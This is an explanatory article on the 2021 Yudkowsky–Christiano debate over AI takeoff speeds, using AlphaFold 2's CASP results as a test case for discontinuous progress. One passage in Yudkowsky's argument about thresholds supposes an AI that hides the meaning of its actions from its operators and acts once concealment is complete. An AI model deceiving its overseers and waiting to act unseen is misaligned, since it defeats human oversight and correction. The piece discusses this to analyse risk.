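# Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 dispute over AlphaFold 2 as a discontinuity in AI progress

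## The 2021 conversations and what AlphaFold 2 did

AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In 2020 it won the field's main contest by a very wide margin. The following year, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated it as evidence about how very powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thought such AI could come in a sudden jump, and he cited AlphaFold 2 as a jump that believers in smooth progress had not expected. Christiano expected years of steady improvement first. He argued that jumps happen in areas with few researchers and little funding, and become rare once an area attracts a lot of money.

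Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. In 2008 he had debated a similar question with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change spread across many firms, and he aimed much of his 2021 writing at Hanson as well. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and had just founded the Alignment Research Center. Both men thought that AI would eventually exceed human abilities and that a badly aligned system could be catastrophic.

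Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on Discord. On the afternoon of 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky began a running commentary on an essay by Christiano, at the request of Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and they continued until after midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September, joined on the 21st by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and again on 3 and 4 November. MIRI published the first log on 22 November 2021 and the others over the next three months. The series, which Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* indexes, also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo on how AI gains capabilities.

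The conversations were chat messages, typed fast and sometimes in bad temper. Yudkowsky wrote at the end of his commentary that he was too tired to argue calmly. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming victories over people like him without offering predictions of his own.

### The four-year doubling test

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay he posted on his blog on 24 February, that somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that this earlier version would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great as the later system could bring.

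"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano called his own view slow takeoff. As a test of it, he predicted that world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any four years that included the one-year doubling would meet the test.

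As of 2021, the world economy normally grew by 3 to 4% a year, which doubles output in about 20 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year (the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19), and doubling in one year requires 100%. So Christiano was predicting that AI would cause a period of growth about five times faster than normal before growth reached 100% a year. He also expected AI capable of producing 50% annual growth to precede AI capable of 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

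Christiano pointed out that the name "slow takeoff" is a little misleading, because the view implies that AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky rejected that description. He replied that the effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who hold the slow view usually expect superintelligence itself to arrive later, so the effects also come later when measured from 2021.

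Yudkowsky himself expected world output to stay near its trend, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He wrote that he would happily argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He thought world output combined so many activities, with so many bottlenecks, that a great improvement in one would barely change the total. Many of the bottlenecks, he argued, are legal. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but must then wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. An AI powerful enough to get around the permissions would no longer need the economy. Christiano answered that plenty of industry escapes such obstruction, including factories, solar panels, semiconductors and the equipment in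 data centres.

The difference matters in practice for anyone preparing for dangerous AI. If Christiano is right, researchers will have years to try out safety methods on weaker systems that already matter, and governments will be making decisions in a world that AI has visibly upended. If Yudkowsky is right, the last year to prepare may look much like any other, and the methods will have to work on a system after researchers have had little practice on its predecessors. Yudkowsky doubted that even a slow takeoff would help much, citing the response to Covid-19 as an example of how governments behave when something enormous is plainly happening. Christiano considered misaligned AI a danger whether takeoff is fast or slow, though he agreed that a fast one makes early preparation more valuable.

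Both men noticed that the test could come out in Christiano's favour while people were still alive to see it, but could vindicate Yudkowsky only at about the time the world ended. They spent hours in September looking for a nearer-term event to bet on and did not settle on one. That gave past cases more weight than they might otherwise have had.

### Protein structures and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is now cheap, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years of laboratory work. The AlphaFold 2 paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), cites about 100,000 unique proteins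 with measured structures, against billions of known sequences. Scientists had been trying for more than 50 years to compute the shape from the sequence.

One way to attempt it is to simulate the physical forces on the atoms, but this took too much computation and was too inexact even for moderately large proteins. The other way, which researchers were turning to by around 2010 according to *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, uses evolution. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolutionary time, even when they sit far apart along the chain. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, for example, the protein may work badly until the other becomes smaller. So a researcher can line up versions of the same protein from many species, look for positions that vary together, and infer that they touch.

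Since 1994, groups have tested their methods against each other in CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, held every two years. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently measured but not yet made public, give entrants only the sequences, and compare the predicted shapes with the measured ones. The field treats CASP as its standard test because nobody can tune a method to the answers.

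CASP's main accuracy score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts what percentage of the amino acids lie within a given distance of their true positions. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and takes the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

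If 60% of the amino acids fall within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is about 84. A prediction can meet the wide cut-offs by getting the overall fold right, but it needs precise placement to earn the last points. By convention, a score above 90 counts as about as good as a laboratory measurement.

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of about 92. It passed 90 on roughly 70% of the targets, according to *Where to From Here?*, a later survey. Jumper and colleagues report the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each chain. The median was 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The field had 146 entries, and the comparison covers 87 protein domains (compact units within a chain), so the lead does not rest on a few targets.

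CASP ranks groups by adding up how far each scored above the average on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, lists AlphaFold 2's total as 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, biochemist David Baker's group. (The 92.1 is a ranking total, unrelated to the median GDT of 92.) Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

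### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind had already won CASP13 in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, that system used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, then a separate procedure to search for a shape that fitted the estimates. AlphaFold 2 is a different model whose network outputs the positions of the atoms directly.

Given a protein's sequence, the program first searches large genetic databases for related sequences and arranges them in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. One of the databases, which the team built with collaborators, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. If laboratories have measured the structures of similar proteins, the program can also use a few of those structures as templates.

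Next, the network refines two tables together through 48 successive blocks of layers. The first table holds the related sequences. The second, the pairwise representation, has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, where the network builds up information about their relative positions in space. Many of the layers use attention, an operation that recomputes each entry as a weighted mixture of other entries, with weights that depend on the entries themselves. In every block, the network uses patterns of joint variation in the first table to update the second, and uses the second to guide attention in the first.

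The pairwise table also has to make geometric sense. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Jumper and colleagues built this into the network by having it process the pairs in triangles, using information about two sides to update the third.

A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them into place step by step. The chain can break during this stage, which lets the network correct one region without moving the rest. The module also works out the angles of the side chains, the parts that branch off the backbone, and estimates how reliable its answer is at each position.

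Finally, the program feeds the output back into the network three times, so a prediction takes four passes and 192 blocks in total. To see how the structure develops, the DeepMind team trained extra structure modules to read out a shape after each block. For some proteins, the network found the right fold within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging pieces until nearly the end.

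The network learned from publicly available measured structures and some of its own more confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. Training took around 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. The team removed components one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to the network's accuracy.

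### What it left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 still needs evolutionary evidence, so proteins with few known relatives remain hard to predict. Its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without the two databases drawn largely from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater, the average GDT score fell by 6.1 points. Most targets' scores hardly changed, but a few dropped by more than 20 points. They guess that the network needs the related sequences to find the rough fold but can refine it without them.

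AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on chains whose shape comes mainly from contact with other kinds of chain. It solves only one part of what biologists call the protein folding problem. It predicts the structure that a laboratory would most probably report, but not how the chain folds into that structure or what other shapes the chain takes while it functions.

### AlphaFold 2 in the logs

AlphaFold 2 comes up in only a few sentences of the conversations, usually alongside AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky first raised it to argue against Christiano's claim that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He granted that the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but said only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures. He added that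 neither had yet had much impact on the real world.

AlphaFold 2 came up again where Christiano asks in his essay for historical examples of a "secret sauce", a key insight that produces a sudden leap. Yudkowsky's examples included the evolution of humans, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2. He said AlphaFold 2 had shocked the field even though the first version had already done so. In his account, its ingredients had precedents scattered around AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. At the end of the commentary, he named it again among the events that had caught people who reason like Hanson "flatfooted".

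Christiano discussed AlphaFold 2 only when Yudkowsky asked him directly, late that evening, whether it counted as a strange prototype that jumps straight to a large impact. He replied that he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". He said he would be surprised by research whose results were worth far more than it had cost. Neither man mentioned a CASP score in that exchange, and they soon moved on to Codex, OpenAI's programming model. They discussed Go and, in November, Atari games in much more detail. A reader has to infer each man's view of AlphaFold 2 from these remarks and from his general argument about how technology advances.

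## Yudkowsky's reading: a close precursor need not have a comparable effect

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI will exist first. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a precursor, an earlier system that contains most of the later one's technology. But he denied that the precursor must have had most of the later system's effect.

He made the argument in pieces over several hours, in the 14 September log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Assembled around AlphaFold 2, it goes like this:

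1. The first AlphaFold was a precursor of AlphaFold 2.
2. Only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures.
3. The parts of AlphaFold 2 had precedents around AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.
4. Nobody else had a system 90% as good before DeepMind built it.
5. So a system can have 95% of a later system's technology without having 95%, or even 10%, of its effect.

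Yudkowsky gave a hypothetical example of an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one. He asked why anyone would expect the earlier AI to have 95% of the later one's intelligence, let alone 95% of its impact.

Some processes have thresholds, so a close precursor need not have a comparable effect. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it was critical. In a reactor, each atom that splits causes some average number of others to split. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction grows by about the same factor. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to behave similarly.

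The environment an AI acts in can have thresholds too. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing. One that could hide everything might act at once. The second AI would be only slightly more capable, but it would have a large effect on the world where the first had none.

He also asked for cases that supported Christiano's view and said he had trouble thinking of a clear one. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. No cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech", by his estimate, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay, arguing that evolution was not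 selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

Examples like these can show that similar technology doesn't guarantee a similar effect, but not how often the inference fails. Yudkowsky said he was only offering possibilities that fit the premise and break the conclusion. Late that night he asked Christiano whether his view ruled out a world-ending prototype with no earlier, hugely profitable prototype containing 90% of its technology. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shares of technology, and that his claim was about what earlier systems could do. He argued that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month.

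That reply shifts the disagreement to a question on which AlphaFold 2 can provide some evidence, because CASP records how well earlier programs predicted protein structures.

### Does AlphaFold 2 fit the argument?

The claim that the first AlphaFold was a precursor is weaker than it looks. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account of the contest, describes the 2020 system as "entirely different" from the one the company entered in 2018. Estimates of distances between amino acids were central to the first version but only a side output of the second. The two programs shared a team, a goal and a good deal of general machine-learning technology. But if the second contained mostly new technology, comparing them can't show what happens when a system has 95% of the technology.

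Yudkowsky's point about combining scattered parts has better support. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had built structure predictors, reviewed AlphaFold 2's likely components before DeepMind had published the details. Two earlier programs, one of them his own, already predicted structure from sequence with a single trainable network. Simpler versions of AlphaFold 2's method for using related sequences were already in the literature. His laboratory had spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three-dimensional space, but the amount of computation they need had slowed the work, and he found it "a bit painful to get scooped".

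The claim that only the second version was accurate enough is mostly right, but it depends on the purpose. According to the official overview of the contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), a GDT above 50 usually means that the backbone has the right fold. The best predictions in 2018 passed 60 even on the hardest proteins, which the organisers count as solving the classical problem for most targets. A biologist who needs to know the positions of individual atoms requires much greater accuracy, which only AlphaFold 2 consistently provided.

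Even so, AlphaFold 2's first practical use was to help laboratories interpret their measurements. An X-ray experiment on a protein crystal records only part of the information needed to work out the structure, and a good prediction can supply a starting guess for the rest. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* examines this use, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the CASP14 predictions had already rescued some problematic crystal structures. AlQuraishi expected programs like AlphaFold to start reducing the need for crystallography only after several years.

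Yudkowsky conceded that neither AlphaFold had changed the world much. This makes AlphaFold 2 a less useful example, because his conclusion is about effects and in 2021 he could point only to a leap in accuracy. He blamed regulation and slow adoption for the lack of impact, as he did with vaccines, but these may not have been the main reason. When DeepMind announced the result, johnswentworth predicted in a comment on adamShimi's post *[Linkpost] AlphaFold* (2020) that it would make little difference to biology or medicine. He argued that researchers mainly want to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they go, and that its shape reveals little about either. Others in the thread disagreed, pointing out that shape helps when designing a molecule to bind to a protein. AlQuraishi also expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost comes at later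 stages, when drugs have to work in living bodies. If johnswentworth and AlQuraishi were right, removing the need for permissions would still have left most of the delay.

### How Christiano measured the jump in Go

A discontinuity is an advance far above the earlier trend on a stated measure. One can state its size as how many more years that trend would have taken to reach the same level. Nobody in the conversations did this for AlphaFold 2, but Christiano did it for Go on 21 September, in the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

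He used Elo, a rating of playing strength in which a lead of 200 points means that the stronger player should take about 76% of the points. Before DeepMind took up the game, Go programs had improved by roughly 200 Elo a year. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo (Christiano calls it AlphaZero), was about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012. So the calculation is:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

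16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of trend

He then lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years. DeepMind used more computing power during play, which he thought accounted for at least two of the years, and testing a program against versions of itself exaggerates differences at the top of the scale. In a later edit he put his best guess at about 10 years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger" than the five he had started with.

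Christiano had begun by measuring Go progress in stones, the handicap given to a weaker player. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen this measure in hindsight because it made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that his "stone" was just a fixed difference in Elo.

### The same calculation for protein structures

The natural measure is the best GDT score on CASP's hardest targets, the proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure. According to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), that score was around 40 in 2016, just before DeepMind entered, and under 60 in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 in 2020.

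The familiar series of scores is less exact than it looks for the years before 2016. Our World in Data (2022) produced its version, which runs from 2006 to 2020, by digitising a chart in Stanford University's 2021 AI Index. But an upper limit on the rate of improvement does not require the early values. AlQuraishi puts the score of a random prediction at about 20. If the best team in 2006 had done no better than that, the score would have risen by 20 points in the ten years to 2016, or 2 points a year. The real trend must have been slower, since the best team did better than chance.

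At 2 points a year, getting from 40 to 87 would have taken another 23.5 years, until about 2039. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 by 2020, so it was at least 19 years ahead. If the 2006 score was 30, the trend was 1 point a year and the lead was 43 years.

AlphaFold 2's lead over the trend shrinks to less than a year if the 2018 result is counted as part of that trend. The score rose by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018, or about 10 a year. At that rate, the next 27 points, starting from 60, would have taken 2.7 years, and AlphaFold 2 took two.

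| Period used for the trend | Points gained a year | When the trend reaches 87 | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | 2 at most | 2039 or later | At least 19 years |
| 2006 to 2018 | 3.3 at most | 2026 or later | At least 6 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | About 10 | Late 2020 | Less than 1 year |

None of these periods is obviously the right one. Ending the trend in 2016 measures both AlphaFolds together and averages over a decade in which progress had already begun to speed up. Abriata and Dal Peraro, official assessors of the 2018 contest, described "2 consecutive huge transformations" in their slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*. The first came in 2016, without DeepMind. Predictions of which amino acids touch were also improving quickly across the field. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, by Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, reports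 that the best group's precision was 47% in 2016 and over 70% in 2018.

However, a line through 2016 and 2018 has only two points, and the second is DeepMind's previous big advance. Including that advance in the trend makes the next one look ordinary. Yudkowsky's complaint about measures chosen in hindsight would apply fairly strongly here.

The trend also depends on which targets are counted. For all proteins, not just the hardest, Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives a top median of 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, followed by stagnation until DeepMind entered. Extending the flat trend from 2002 to 2016 would therefore never reach AlphaFold 2's 92.4. Abriata and Dal Peraro also warn that the definition of the hardest category may vary between contests, though they considered 2016 and 2018 roughly comparable. The organisers judged the 2020 targets harder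 than those of the previous few contests, so the raw scores may understate the gain that year.

GDT makes a straight line look more plausible than it should. The score can't go above 100, and a field gaining 10 points a year from 60 in 2018 would hit that ceiling in 2022. Distances have no such ceiling. Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a GDT of 80 with an average error of about 2.5 Å, and 90 with about 1.5 Å. Gaining 10 points a year would have given 80 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 scored 87, which corresponds to about 1.8 Å, so its score was only 7 points above the trend but its error was more than a quarter smaller. That improvement equals about one year of progress if errors had been halving every two years, and nearly two and a half years if they had been halving every five.

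An expectation formed before the event avoids some of these choices. After seeing the first AlphaFold's results in the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi predicted a median GDT between 70 and 90 across all targets by 2022. He also expected, though he had not written it down, that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that expectation, AlphaFold 2 was about eight years early. He had expected a median error of 4 Å by 2022 and thought 1.6 Å would take until the end of the decade. AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 Å in 2020, nine or ten years early. He is one expert and was partly relying on memory, but his figures are probably a fairer guide than either extreme in the table. They are also close to Christiano's figure of 10 years for Go.

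### The gap to the runner-up, and how long it lasted

No rival seems to have been 90% as good as AlphaFold 2, whichever measure is used. CASP's chair, John Moult, said that on moderately difficult targets the other teams' best scores were typically 75, against around 90 for AlphaFold 2. That is 83% as high, or 79% after subtracting the 20 points available by chance from both scores. The runner-up's median backbone error was nearly three times AlphaFold 2's. Other groups beat it on only four of 96 targets, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. AlQuraishi found proteins on which AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next best method scored about 20, no better than a random guess.

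AlphaFold 2's ranking total was more than two and a half times the runner-up's, but that ratio is a poor guide to how much more accurate its predictions were. CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment* explains that the organisers measure each group's lead over the average in standard deviations. A group can therefore build up a large total on targets where the other groups' scores are close together, even if its predictions are only somewhat better.

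Such a lead was unusual for CASP. The top groups had often finished close together, and even the first AlphaFold did best on only about a third of the targets in 2018. By 2020 the other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and programs that ran without human help did about as well as the best groups had in 2018.

Other groups quickly closed much of the remaining gap. In July 2021, less than eight months after the CASP14 results, David Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, which came near AlphaFold 2's accuracy without matching it. The group had started from DeepMind's conference talk, which AlQuraishi called "almost entirely devoid of detail". DeepMind released its own code the same month. In 2022, AlQuraishi and collaborators released OpenFold, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 trained from scratch to about the same accuracy.

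Independent designs took longer to catch up. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, AlphaFold 2 still had an average GDT of 73 on proteins from the 2022 contest, compared with 61.6 for Meta's ESMFold, and RoseTTAFold mostly scored lower than ESMFold. These scores are lower than in 2020 because the targets were different. On complexes of several proteins, the success rate rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, largely because other teams had built DeepMind's software into their own.

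So Yudkowsky was right that nobody else had an equivalent in November 2020, but DeepMind's exclusive knowledge did not last long. It is harder to say how long rivals would have needed on their own. AlQuraishi stressed that nobody knew whether a solution was within reach until AlphaFold 2. Learning that it was must have saved rivals some time. An eight-month lead would also be plenty for the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared, which might need only days.

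### Did it catch believers in smooth progress by surprise?

Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaFold 2 had caught such people flatfooted can be checked against past forecasts. A commenter on the published log looked at Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tend to agree with Christiano about takeoff. From early 2019, they had put the chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 at more than 80%. AlphaFold 2 did not strictly meet the question's definition of a breakthrough. The commenter thought the forecasters had not been very surprised by the breakthrough itself, but had probably been surprised by how early it came.

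That is thin evidence, as the commenter acknowledged. A forecast for 2031 doesn't show what people expected by 2020. If they had thought a breakthrough equally likely each year until one happened, an 80% chance over the 12 years from 2019 would imply about a 24% chance in the first two. People who expected gradual improvement would presumably have put more of the probability in later years. The question also opened after the first AlphaFold had won its contest, so it can't show what anyone expected before DeepMind entered the field.

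The charge therefore holds up better for the date than for the achievement, but there is little reason to apply it only to people who shared Christiano's views. AlQuraishi wrote that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid", and he was judging the problem as a specialist, with no theory of AI takeoff to defend. Yudkowsky had not predicted the pace either. He told Christiano that events from 2015 to 2020 had turned out even further from Hanson's expectations than his own predictions were, and that he had been wrong in this respect.

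## Christiano's reading: jumps become rarer as investment grows

Christiano judged surprising technologies by comparing their value with their development cost. In the 14 September log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth little, but he did not know enough about it to make this comparison. He added that even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case somebody had picked because it worked well, since such a case is little evidence about the projects that returned nothing.

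Christiano was less dismissive in a later log with Cotra and Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 was the sort of advance that should stop happening as AI matures, Christiano agreed that it was. He called protein folding "a datapoint against my view", though not a strong one.

### Why a crowded field should progress smoothly

Christiano's argument combines two generalisations, which he gave on 23 September in the log by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. The first is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, especially in areas that many people have already searched. The second, of which he was slightly less sure, is that bigger potential returns usually attract more people. Large improvements that take little work should therefore remain mainly where few people have looked, and success in those places tends not to be worth much.

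Carl Shulman, a researcher who shared much of Christiano's outlook, gave the law of large numbers as a reason. Suppose a field's progress in a year is the sum of n independent advances, each with a standard deviation equal to its average size. The standard deviation of the year's progress is then 1/√n of its average, which is 50% for a field with four advances a year and 5% for one with 400.

Christiano's argument works only if no single advance can outweigh all the others. Yudkowsky thought one might, and he expected that AI would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, to become as capable as people. Christiano thought that even the methods for training deep neural networks, which Yudkowsky considered a big insight, were an accumulation of small ones developed in different places.

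Christiano measured the size of an advance by asking how much more computing power the previous best method would need to match it. His most awkward example was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He estimated from the figures in the original 2017 paper that it had made machine translation 10 to 100 times more efficient. He admitted this surprised him and counted against his view. He thought AlphaFold was probably an even bigger advance. But he expected these factors to shrink as fields grew, to less than 2 for the tasks through which AI would transform the world.

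Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work. But he doubted that more money would buy proportionally more of the right kind of work, because teams of core researchers often don't scale well beyond about 50 people. He also thought Christiano was assuming that investors would recognise the right path early and fund it. He pointed out that vaccine factories would have been enormously valuable at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and nobody had them ready.

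### Go as the model case

Go fits Christiano's argument well. One person had written most of Zen, one of the strongest Go programs before DeepMind took up the game, and a better Go program was worth little money. Christiano said that "pulling an AlphaGo" is what happens when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He noted in the log with his colleagues that even the AlphaGo prototype had involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt, so its win was no surprise.

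Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make a past event sound predictable. He didn't remember AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat the professionals. But Shulman says in his log with Yudkowsky that he bet in advance on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, largely because of the earlier trend and DeepMind's greatly increased spending. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them.

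But Shulman also knew that an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, so he had seen part of the jump before he bet. The bet is some evidence that spending helps to forecast progress, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when a large laboratory would enter the field.

### Was protein folding a small field?

Christiano predicted that far more people had worked on AlphaFold than on the other entries to the protein-folding contest. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had used about 20 deep-learning researchers, and that the largest previous effort had used one to three less impressive ones. He found it plausible that DeepMind had also used 1,000 times as much computing power. But he thought the smaller team would have fallen far short of AlphaFold 2 even with that much, because it would not have thought of DeepMind's approach.

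Their guesses about DeepMind look about right. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors and lists 19 of them as equal contributors. Few academic laboratories could have put that many people on a single program. Computing power was probably less of an obstacle. The final 11-day training run was modest next to those of the large language models of the time, although this comparison leaves out the earlier experiments.

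Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if a newcomer as big as all the previous efforts put together came to dominate, especially if those efforts had been poorly coordinated. DeepMind was larger than each rival, but probably not that big. If each of the 146 entries in 2020 represented one person working full-time for the two years since the previous contest, the total would be 292 person-years. Twenty people at DeepMind would have put in 40, about a seventh as much. Some laboratories submitted several entries, and many entrants had other work, so the true gap may have been smaller. But the calculation excludes work done for earlier contests, going back to 1994.

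Unlike Go, protein folding had occupied professional scientists for half a century and had obvious uses in medicine. But it lacked a large, well-funded team of machine-learning specialists. That helps Christiano explain why the jump was possible, but it is a problem for his claim that valuable goals attract investment, because if better predictions were worth a lot, somebody should have assembled such a team sooner.

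Yudkowsky expected more cases like this. He thought the world was full of problems to which nobody had seriously applied modern AI, and that announcements like AlphaFold's could continue for another decade. Christiano replied that these announcements didn't surprise him, because his claim was that big wins become less likely within an individual industry as it grows, even if new areas keep opening up elsewhere.

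### Was its value small?

The other way to reconcile AlphaFold 2 with Christiano's argument is to say that AlphaFold 2 wasn't worth much. Christiano had said it would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right if DeepMind produced a demonstration worth perhaps ten times its research costs. A demonstration worth about as much as everything the company had ever spent on research might also count, if the accounting was careful. The demonstration also had to be something that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, could not have supplied instead.

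The 2024 Nobel Prize is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 matters to science, but it doesn't show how much money the model's predictions are worth. Sales wouldn't show this either, because DeepMind gave most of the benefit away. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, free to use. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed betting on Codex's income, Yudkowsky had raised the same problem that a product can earn much less than it is worth to its users.

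A rough calculation shows how low the tenfold mark could be for AlphaFold alone. Suppose the project cost $50 million and measuring one structure in a laboratory costs $100,000. If the predictions replaced 5,000 measurements, they would be worth $500 million, ten times the project's cost. Those 5,000 would be one in 40,000 of the published structures. These costs are assumptions, most of the 200 million proteins would never have been measured, and a prediction cannot always fully replace an experiment. Still, AlphaFold 2 has very likely repaid its cost comfortably.

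DeepMind's entire research spending is a much higher bar, since it includes Go, Atari and its other projects. To clear it, AlphaFold 2 would probably need a large effect on medicine, where AlQuraishi expected little in the short term. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, so most of any such benefit would still lie ahead in 2026.

The calculation also depends on how long it would have taken to reach the same accuracy without DeepMind. If somebody else would have done it a year later, only one year of the benefit counts. AlQuraishi's expectations before the event suggest it would have taken eight years or more, which would make AlphaFold 2 a more serious problem for Christiano.

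His guess that its value was "pretty small" therefore looks wrong if that value is measured against the project's cost, but is easier to defend if it is measured against the industries he had in mind, which would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In November he said that big AI applications achieved through clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view, provided one put numbers on "big" and "uncrowded". AlphaFold 2 is that kind of event, but probably a fairly small one by his standards.

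### The Wright Flyer objection

At the end of the first night's discussion, Yudkowsky raised an objection that would apply even if investors put a trillion dollars into AI. He argued that a field can be crowded overall while very few people work on the part that turns out to matter. The world was spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor. Companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo. In the same way, he thought, the AI that ends the world could be an odd prototype outside the main work of a huge industry.

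Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became an industry as it improved. He thought this need for improvement was closely connected to why so few people had been working on aviation. Ajeya Cotra said that the height a machine could fly could jump because few people were trying to increase it. She contrasted this with the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce and which the first flight did not change. She added that, on Christiano's view, AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight.

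The atomic bomb is harder to explain this way, and Christiano called it a more extreme case than almost any other technology. But he said it took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He also thought that its advantage per dollar over conventional weapons was not enormous at first.

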